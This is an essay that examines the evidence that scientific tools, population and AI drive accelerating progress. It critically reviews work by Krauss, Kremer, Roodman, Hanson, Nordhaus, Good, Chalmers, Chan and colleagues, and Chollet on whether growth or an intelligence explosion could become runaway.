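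The sample also consists entirely of successes. Krauss's *Redefining the scientific method* reports that scientists used statistics in 62 per cent of major discoveries, but they also use statistics in many unimportant papers. To estimate how much a new tool raises the chance of a discovery, one would also have to count the new tools that led to nothing. A similar problem affects his argument against Kuhn. *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* finds that scientists have abandoned only 1 per cent of the discoveries in the sample, but prize committees and textbook authors have already left out most of the ideas that failed, such as the theory that heat is a fluid, which Carnot used.

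Krauss's best evidence is that discoveries often follow soon after the tool that made them possible, and that several people could have made them. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) applies this argument to lucky discoveries. Scientists reported a lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries, but they were typically using a new tool that would have led others to the same surprise. One of its examples is X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895 while experimenting with a discharge tube. However, physicists had been using such tubes for about 20 years, so the tool alone does not explain the timing of the discovery.

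The delay between tool and discovery also seems to be shrinking. AcademicJobs gives an average delay of 30 years in the 1800s, whereas 51 per cent of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. This might mean that the cycle of tools and discoveries is speeding up, or only that new tools now appear so often that almost any discovery will come shortly after one. Krauss's statistical models, which control for factors such as discipline and geography, explain at most a quarter of the variation in the outcomes they study.

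He also examined where the ten most productive tools came from, and his findings fit the idea of a loop well. Their inventors were usually trying to overcome a defect in an existing tool. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge, which separates tiny particles by spinning them, because he could not learn enough about them with the microscopes of the time. His student Arne Tiselius found that the ultracentrifuge also had limits and invented electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field. Most of the ten were cheap. Ernest Lawrence spent about $25 on his first working particle accelerator in 1929, or $467 in today's money.

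Several of Krauss's own examples cast doubt on his conclusion that such tools generally come from practical problems and not from abstract theory. Charles Townes's maser, the forerunner of the laser, relied on an effect that Albert Einstein had predicted in 1917. Max von Laue, a theorist, reasoned that if X-rays were waves, crystals should scatter them in a pattern. LIGO, the pair of detectors that first registered gravitational waves in 2015, did so by measuring a movement 10,000 times smaller than a proton. Einstein had predicted these waves a century earlier, and without his prediction nobody would have had a reason to build anything so sensitive.

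### Tools for thought

Some tools help people think rather than see, and writing is the oldest major example. Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses for generations and found that they repeat in a cycle of about 18 years, a pattern that would be very hard to spot from memory. Writing also protects techniques from being lost, as may have happened in Tasmania and Melanesia.

Printing gave each scholar more to compare. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein pointed out in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that the young Tycho Brahe could own two rival sets of astronomical tables, one based on Ptolemy and one on Copernicus. In 1563 he checked both against the sky and found both wrong, and he spent much of his life making better observations. But China had printing centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, and no scientific revolution followed there. Cheap books may have been necessary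 for the scientific revolution in Europe, but they were not enough to cause it.

Computers are tools for thought that scientists can also use for experiments. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation with numbers rounded to three decimal places. The new forecast soon looked nothing like the old one, and his attempt to understand why helped found chaos theory. Engineers also design new chips on computers, because no one could lay out billions of transistors by hand.

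Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to start such a loop deliberately. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) he treated a trained person and their language, equipment and methods as a single system for solving problems. Changing any part could change what the whole system could do. To illustrate this, he tied a pencil to a brick, had people write with it, and asked how civilisation would have developed if all pencils had been so clumsy.

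Engelbart proposed starting with the people who build computer tools. If they used their own tools in their work, each improvement would help them make the next. He called this "bootstrapping". His group used its own system every day to write programs and reports. In 1968 it showed an audience in San Francisco a mouse, linked documents and two people editing the same text while they talked by video.

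Engelbart's work did not lead to runaway progress. Newcomers found the system hard to learn, the group lost much of its funding in the 1970s, and several members left for a new research centre at Xerox. The computer industry adopted the mouse but neglected the plan for improving the process of improvement. Each cycle of Engelbart's loop needed people to learn the latest version and somebody to pay for the next one. Believers in an intelligence explosion expect machines to remove the delay caused by learning, but finding funding would still take time.

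### Inventions that led nowhere

In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow ball that spun when jets of steam escaped from it. Nobody developed it into a useful engine. It had very little power, and Hero's contemporaries had neither good enough metalwork nor a pressing need for something better. The Antikythera mechanism, a bronze calculator that Greek craftsmen built around the second or first century BC, is a more striking case. It used more than 30 gears to predict eclipses, and nothing as complex survives from the next thousand years. Price, who stressed the importance of instruments, spent much of his career studying the mechanism.

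Many economists would say that Alexandria lacked a market for steam engines. Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that the steam engine was worth developing in Britain because wages were high and coal was cheap. Newcomen's engine burned so much fuel that it was worth running mainly at coal mines, and in most other countries it would have lost money. Other historians dispute his wage figures. Other economists stress institutions, such as courts and parliaments that prevent rulers from seizing an inventor's profits.

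Mokyr gives more weight to culture. He argues that during the Enlightenment, European scholars and craftsmen came to believe that people could improve their lives by studying nature, and that they had a duty to share what they learned. Heretical thinkers could also move to another country and keep publishing, which made new ideas hard to suppress. Krauss replies that national scientific societies took off only after the invention of the microscope and telescope. This is some evidence that instruments helped create the institutions, but it does not explain why people began pointing lenses at the sky after three centuries of using them to read.

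The early history of the telescope suggests that a tool can both lead to discoveries and result from the conditions around it. By 1611 at least four people in England, Italy and Germany had used telescopes to observe sunspots, mostly without knowing of each other's work. When several people make the same discovery so soon after a tool becomes available, the tool has made the discovery likely, not just possible. But more than one person also invented the telescope at about the same time. Another Dutchman applied for a patent within weeks of Lipperhey, who failed to get his partly because others already knew how to make the device. Good glass, skilled lens-grinders and eager buyers had presumably made the telescope likely as well. Hero's Alexandria lacked these conditions, and an ingenious machine there led to almost nothing.

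### AI tools in science

AI is a current test of whether better tools lead to more knowledge. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI and checked a sample of its choices against human experts' judgements. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Their teams were 19 per cent smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members. Junior scientists who used AI took 7.3 years on average to lead a project of their own, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

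AI may not explain all of these differences, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

Hao and colleagues' other main result is that AI shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63 per cent. They used software to place each paper at a point in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how far batches of papers spread from their centre. Batches of AI papers spread that much less than batches of other papers. The study did not observe science as a whole becoming narrower, and AI papers were only 0.75 per cent of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed it by 4.63 per cent. Papers that rely on any single kind of tool, such as the electron microscope, might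 also cover a narrower range of topics than all other papers, and a comparison with other tools would show whether AI is unusual.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They take this to mean that researchers crowd around popular results without building on each other's work. The most likely reason for the crowding is that scientists used AI most where there was already plenty of data to analyse. But most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, and the evidence on large language models is still preliminary.

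If this is right, AI has so far been less like Galileo's telescope than like a faster way to study what telescopes have already recorded. Kohli (2026), of Google DeepMind, makes a stronger case for AI in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, calling it the newest scientific instrument and citing the company's success in predicting the shapes of proteins. Its program AlphaFold was a great achievement, but it learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had spent half a century measuring, largely with X-rays, NMR and electron microscopes. The neuroscientist Tim Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, doubts that speed is what science needs. He borrows a comparison with adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the delay.

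*Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), an article in *Nature*, argues that AI might do more for discovery by helping to design instruments. In 2025, Mario Krenn and two colleagues reported that a search program had found layouts for gravitational-wave detectors that outperform the best human designs in simulation. Physicists would still have to find the money to build one, and then wait for a collision in space that it could detect.

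## Is human progress accelerating towards a singularity?

The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, as David Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. In the Middle Ages a doubling took centuries, and the earliest doublings probably took millennia. This long-run acceleration supports the third step in the argument from tools. A singularity also requires growth to be hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the last, and to stay that way.

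### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known claim that progress accelerates according to a law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that evolution, first in biology and then in technology, uses the results of each stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster. In his view, a technology such as computing grows exponentially, and the rate of its exponential growth also rises exponentially.

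Kurzweil estimated that the pace of progress doubles about every ten years. If so, the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of its first years. This is roughly the sum of ten years at twice that pace, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times. Letting the pace rise smoothly gives about 15,000 years. But progress never becomes infinitely fast if its pace doubles every ten years, or even if the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil nevertheless treats the trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

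No single technology grows exponentially for long. Most follow an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as engineers exhaust the method. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil argued that a new method takes over as the old one reaches its limits, so that a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

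Computing has supported his claim so far. Around 2005, when chipmakers could no longer raise clock speeds much, they ran more processors side by side, and computation kept getting cheaper. In air travel, jets also replaced propellers, but the supersonic Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor, and passengers now fly at about the speed of a 1960s airliner. The need for a new method doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anybody will pay for it.

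### The countdown to the Singularity

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* of milestones from the origin of life, through the first mammals, farming and printing, to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took. Both scales go up in powers of ten. The points lie close to a straight line, from gaps of more than a billion years down to a few decades.

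The biologist P. Z. Myers objected in 2009 that Kurzweil had picked his milestones arbitrarily. Kurzweil had already tried to address this criticism in the book by plotting 15 lists of key events from other sources, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The events on these lists also fell near a straight line. This is a fair answer to the charge that he chose events to suit his theory, but all the compilers lived at about the same time and knew the recent past best.

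Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the straight line on Kurzweil's chart could appear even if nothing has sped up. If a historian always picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on the chart. A historian who did the same in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with the countdown ending in 1500.

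Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected many of the lists, concluded instead that change was already at its fastest and would slow down. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted the milestones with both an exponential curve and an S-curve, and preferred the S-curve. His forecast has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, because a list of memorable events is no better evidence of a slowdown than of an acceleration. Things people can count would be better evidence.

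### The population curve that ended in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and had found a formula that fitted them with a typical error of 7 per cent:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

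Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until November 2026. It doubles whenever the remaining time halves and becomes infinite when no time remains.

The three researchers tried a curve of this kind because people can talk and co-operate, so a larger population might protect its members better and grow faster. Most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth. The pattern seemed very stable. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

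The curve continued to fit world population for a few more decades. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was above the curve in 1994. The formula then quickly overshot, giving 96 billion people for the start of 2025, when there were about 8.2 billion. The actual figure for 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

### More people, more ideas

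*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offers a possible explanation for why such an odd formula fit 2,000 years of history. It derives a similar curve from two simple assumptions about technology and food.

He began with a peculiarity of ideas. If one farmer eats a loaf, nobody else can eat it. If she works out a better way to rotate crops, every other farmer can use the method and she loses nothing. Economists describe ideas as *non-rival* for this reason. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. So if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and all of them benefit from every one. In Kremer's model,

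growth rate of technology = g × p

where p is the population and g measures how inventive the average person is.

His other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short. Let output be A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and income per person falls as the population rises. Population stops growing when people have only enough to live on. A better technology raises that ceiling, and the population grows until it reaches the new one. This gives

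growth rate of population = (growth rate of technology)/(1 − α)

Kremer suggested one third as a generous value for 1 − α, roughly land's share of output. At that value, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

Putting the two equations together gives

growth rate of population = g × p/(1 − α)

If the population doubles, so does its growth rate, and the next doubling takes half as long. This is hyperbolic growth. Kremer tested this model against estimates of world population going back a million years. The last column of the table divides each growth rate by the population in billions, so it would be constant if the model were exactly right.

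| Year | Population | Growth per year afterwards | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.41% |

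The last column varies widely, but much less than the growth rate, which rose nearly 7,000-fold between the first row and 1960. Kremer thought that early populations might have grown faster than his model predicts because people were still settling new land. Wars and epidemics, such as the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, also interrupted the pattern by briefly shrinking the world's population.

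The early population figures are partly guesswork. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled most of the ancient figures, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer pointed out that they saw history as sudden advances followed by stagnation, so their guesses were unlikely to favour his theory. He also got similar results from three other sets of estimates, though population historians often borrow from one another.

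One objection is that China and India had enormous populations for centuries without leading the modern world in technology. Kremer answered that ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is everyone who might eventually share them. Belgium, for example, is rich mostly because it uses other people's inventions well. He also accepted that poverty and bad institutions can make people less inventive, which weakens comparisons between countries but need not affect the world trend over thousands of years.

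A more serious problem is how strongly population affects invention. Kremer assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. In Henrich's model of toolmaking, improvement rises only with the logarithm of the number of learners. With that logarithm in Kremer's first equation, growth would still speed up but would not reach infinity at any date. A weaker version of Kremer's assumption does lead to a singularity. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population still rises with about the two-thirds power of population, and any positive power is enough.

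### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's most original test uses a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut most contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island nearby. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have developed technology faster.

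By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of five regions falling into the predicted order at random is one in 120. Kremer also chose a value for inventiveness that gave the correct population density for the Old World, and used it to calculate how densely settled each region should have been.

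| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania would hardly change while the Old World grew rapidly, but its prediction for the Americas is about a sixth of the actual figure. It also requires a higher value for inventiveness than the one Kremer got from the history of world population.

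Kremer's comparison of five regions cannot rule out other explanations. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming, and that crops spread easily from east to west because the climate changes less in that direction. These advantages would have put Eurasia ahead even if population had no effect on invention. Kremer's test is better evidence that isolation slows technological progress than that his equation is correct.

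### Why the curve broke

Roodman reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The average woman had about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. If Kremer's simple model had continued to hold, the growth rate would have kept rising as the population grew.

A more general version of Kremer's model allows for this. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so when technology improves quickly enough, income rises above subsistence. As incomes rise, people at first have more surviving children, then fewer, and population growth slows. The economist Oded Galor favours the explanation that modern technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and put more money and effort into each.

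Von Foerster and his colleagues had expected that people would need to limit population growth deliberately, perhaps by taxing large families. China did use coercion, but in most countries couples chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated. Their choices broke the loop because, although more people still meant more ideas and ideas still raised output, higher output no longer led to more people.

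The economy kept growing without that link, but more steadily. Output per person in the United States has risen by an average of about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration. Many poorer countries have grown faster, but mainly by adopting technology that richer ones already had. In countries at the technological frontier, output per person appears to have grown exponentially over the past 150 years.

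### One curve or several?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that history had followed a single curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, tried to describe two million years of world output as a series of exponential "modes". His preferred model has three:

| Mode | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
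| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The growth rate is steady within each mode and jumps when a new one takes over. Hanson suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. His model missed the data by 1.7 per cent on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. This comparison somewhat favours Hanson's model, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs only two or three.

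Hanson then estimated the effect of another jump. Each earlier jump had made growth about 150 to 240 times faster, counting the change from the slow evolution of animal brains to human hunting as the first. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to one to two weeks. In a later version, Hanson estimated a doubling time of days and thought the new mode might appear within the next century.

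He called the evidence weak, and three jumps are a tiny sample, especially since one is in brain size rather than economic output. His estimate for industry, a doubling of output every 6.3 years, also looks too fast, since it implies growth of nearly 12 per cent a year. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and his model implied that growth would gradually speed up, but the next doubling took 19 years.

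Roodman, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, returned to a single curve but added chance. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a technical paper of 2020, he modelled the growth rate of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) as

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

where Y is gross world product, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ allows for decay. The exponent B determines the shape of the curve. At zero, growth is exponential on average, and above zero it tends towards hyperbolic growth. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, whose effects carry forward into later years.

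Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC (about $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars) to 2019 ($73.6 trillion). He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If one ignores decay, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. He then ran thousands of simulated histories. Of those starting in 10,000 BC, some reached infinite output by 3000 BC, while others had not reached it by AD 5000. Of those starting in 2019, half reached it by 2047, and almost all did eventually.

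He didn't believe that output would become infinite, and he tested where the model went wrong. For each date, he used only earlier data to simulate the next figure, then compared thelot with actual output. Output in 1820 was as high as the top 5 per cent of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a sharper break than a single curve allows, which supports Hanson's view. Every figure since 1990 was surprisingly low, so recent growth has been slower than the curve predicts.

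The predicted date has also moved as data were added. When Roodman stopped his data in 2000, the median date for infinity was 2031, and adding the next 19 years of growth moved it 16 years later. Because the date recedes almost as fast as time passes, it is not a good guide to when anything will happen. The date also depends on which period is used. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives an infinite economy between 1700 and 2000 by extrapolating from the first five centuries AD, and around 2100 by extrapolating from the next five. Roodman conceded in a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

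He concluded that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look. The feedback that speeds up growth can also destroy something growth depends on. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy shot upwards and then collapsed to nothing.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, thought it more useful to look for early signs of a singularity in current statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that whether a singularity occurs depends on how easily computers and the information they produce can replace other things.

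Suppose computing becomes very cheap. If people can easily replace cars, meals and houses with digital goods, they will spend a growing share of their money on digital goods, and the whole economy will start to grow as fast as computing. If they still want cars, meals and houses, computing will take up a small share of spending, and the rest of the economy will limit overall growth. The same reasoning applies to production. If machines can easily replace workers, income will shift from wages to the owners of capital, firms will build more machines, and growth will accelerate.

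Nordhaus turned this into a set of tests, which he ran mostly on American data. He looked for faster productivity growth, more capital for each dollar of output, faster wage growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of information technology in total capital. Most of the tests were negative. Those two shares had risen, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was close.

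His data end before the spread of large language models, so the tests cannot show whether the latest AI is different. They are still a better way to find out than extending a curve from 10,000 BC, because anyone can repeat them as new figures appear. But they may detect a change late, since AI might speed up research inside a few laboratories for some time before it affected productivity or wages across a whole country.

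### Could AI restore the loop?

The break in the population curve suggests how growth could start to accelerate again. When incomes double, families do not usually have twice as many children, but companies can buy twice as many computers. If AI could do the work of inventors, the number of inventors, counting AIs, would again rise with output. Davidson (2021) examined whether this could raise world growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100 in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*

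This argument explains the past better than an unbroken curve does. Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the most plausible models assume new ideas take more and more effort to find. In these models, a steadily growing number of researchers produces steady economic growth, which is roughly what the richest countries have had since 1880. Growth accelerates in the same models when higher output increases the number of researchers. So one can accept that growth has been steady for over a century and still think that AI might make it explode.

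Machines could also restart the loop at a faster pace. When human population growth peaked in 1968, doubling the population would still have taken about 33 years, and each new person needed years of upbringing and education before inventing anything. Engineers train an AI model once and can then run as many copies as they have computers for. Roodman's calculations suggest that growth could still explode as research gets harder, if every input grows with output. In his illustrative model, growth remains unstable unless each advance makes the next one far harder than American data suggest.

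However, the historical evidence is about people. A new person can do any job in the loop, from having an idea to building a prototype and persuading a farmer to try it. Kremer's data show what may happen when the number of such people rises, but they provide no test of machines that can do only part of the work. Suppose AI did nine tenths of the work of invention instantly, while people did the rest at their old speed. Invention would become ten times faster, an enormous change, but this would happen only once. After that, the number of people would again set the pace, and that number no longer rises with income.

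## Why might machines that design machines cause an intelligence explosion?

People have always designed machines, so progress has depended on how many people there are and how well they think. A machine that was better than people at designing machines could build a successor that was better still, and the successor could do the same. I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, and most later arguments for an intelligence explosion are versions of it.

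### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
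4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two. If people designed the original machine, it also follows that the machine could design something better than itself, since it can design better machines than people can. But the argument doesn't show how much better the new machine would be. If the gains halved with each new machine, there would be no explosion, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

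Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one soon. Most of the paper is about how the brain stores meaning and memories, because he believed that engineers would have to understand human thought better before they could build such a machine. They have since made a great deal of progress without a theory of human thought.

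### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to state the argument precisely enough that opponents would have to say which part they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

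1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", which covers wars, shortages and decisions not to build the machines. He thought such a decision, by people or by the machines themselves, was the most likely obstacle to an explosion.

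Chalmers had two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain seems to be a kind of machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who plan ahead ought to manage it faster.

To get from human-level AI to AI+, engineers need a method they can extend. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers notes that doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. A more accurate simulation of a brain would not be more intelligent either. Engineers can extend machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training the system for longer. Companies now build their most capable AI systems this way, so the premise that engineers will have an extendible method looks stronger than it did in 2010.

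The argument for an intelligence explosion depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers and can therefore design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If this continues, the forty-ninth generation will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the original makers. This assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis* and describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

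His main evidence for it is that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. For example, Turing helped invent the computer, and the average person invented nothing comparable. But Turing drew on earlier logicians, and other people developed the electronics. We can also learn little from one famous inventor about whether the gains would stay proportionate for dozens of generations of machines.

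In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument that a teacher suggested at one of his talks. In the parody, a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anybody would believe this, although it has the same form as Good's argument. The most likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, partly because a pupil's brain can hold only so much. Engineers, by contrast, can give an AI system a larger network and copy everything it has learned into another machine, but these differences do not prove that the proportionality thesis is true of AI.

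### When a machine replaces its maker

Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades. This is a feedback loop, but people are still part of it, and they do not think any faster when the chips improve.

Suppose designing a chip takes 100 days of calculation and 100 days of human thought. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the total from 200 days to just over 100, and even an infinitely fast one would save only another couple of hours. If the computer also did the thinking a thousand times faster than humans, the whole job would take less than five hours. A computer ten times faster still would cut this to less than half an hour.

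Engelbart's tools helped their makers build better tools, but people had to learn each new version, which limited how fast the loop could run. With full recursive self-improvement, machines would replace their human makers, so human thought would no longer limit its speed.

Engineers will probably automate the work gradually. If machines took over 90 of the 100 days of thought in the example, the job could take about 10 days, and if they took over 99, about one. Each further step towards full automation would speed up the work more than the last.

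### A research workforce that enlarges itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September, is the most prominent recent version of the argument. Chan's 21 co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark know how AI companies work from the inside, but they also have an interest in people believing their companies' products are powerful.

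Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. This definition does not require growth to become infinite. In their account, AI systems add to the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

The feedback loop is faster in software than in hardware. Someone who discovers a better way to make chips may wait years for a factory, whereas a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately. Software improvements can also directly increase the number of AI researchers, because a company that halves the computing power each one needs can run twice as many on the same chips.

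Chan and colleagues also estimated how large the workforce might be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a day. In tests of AI research ability, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average when attempting tasks for up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading AI companies employ.

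This calculation assumes that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may be wrong. Much of the computing power also goes to serving customers. 20 million copies of one model may also make the same mistakes or have the same ideas, so they would be less useful than 20 million different people.

The growth of the workforce matters more than its initial size. The price of running a model with a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a company could run 100 times as many AI researchers for the same money after eight months to just over two years. Some of the fall came from cheaper hardware, so reaching that number through software alone would take longer. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow a hundredfold.

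Chan and colleagues argue that the size of the workforce matters by asking what would happen if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers. Progress would probably slow down a great deal, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many researchers would speed it up equally. A restaurant that normally has ten cooks would serve dinner very late with only one, but if it had a hundred, they would mostly get in one another's way.

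### Can intelligence grow apart from its surroundings?

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He concluded that nobody can increase it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. He noted that children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities, and suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

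Chollet's most technical argument is that the "no free lunch" theorem rules out general intelligence. The theorem shows that no problem-solving method can beat random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this argument and called the theorem trivial.

Yudkowsky explained why it does not apply by considering someone who is trying to predict a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, an old rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's gives the chance of another head as

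(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss about a two-thirds chance of heads. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts heads with 73 per cent probability. A person is more general still, because someone who sees heads and tails alternate will expect the pattern to continue, while Laplace's rule will only approach a probability of one half. None of these methods would help if every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, as the no-free-lunch theorem assumes, because the past would then be no guide to the future. In the real world, patterns tend to continue, so one method can be much more general than another.

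Chollet's point about culture is harder to dismiss. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems using aids such as tools. Techne has grown enormously while people's brains have changed little, as Henrich's idea of the collective brain would also suggest. Yudkowsky replied that people and chimpanzees live on the same planet, but only people have walked on the Moon, so brains evidently matter too. Both points are right, because rockets required human brains, but people had those brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they built one.

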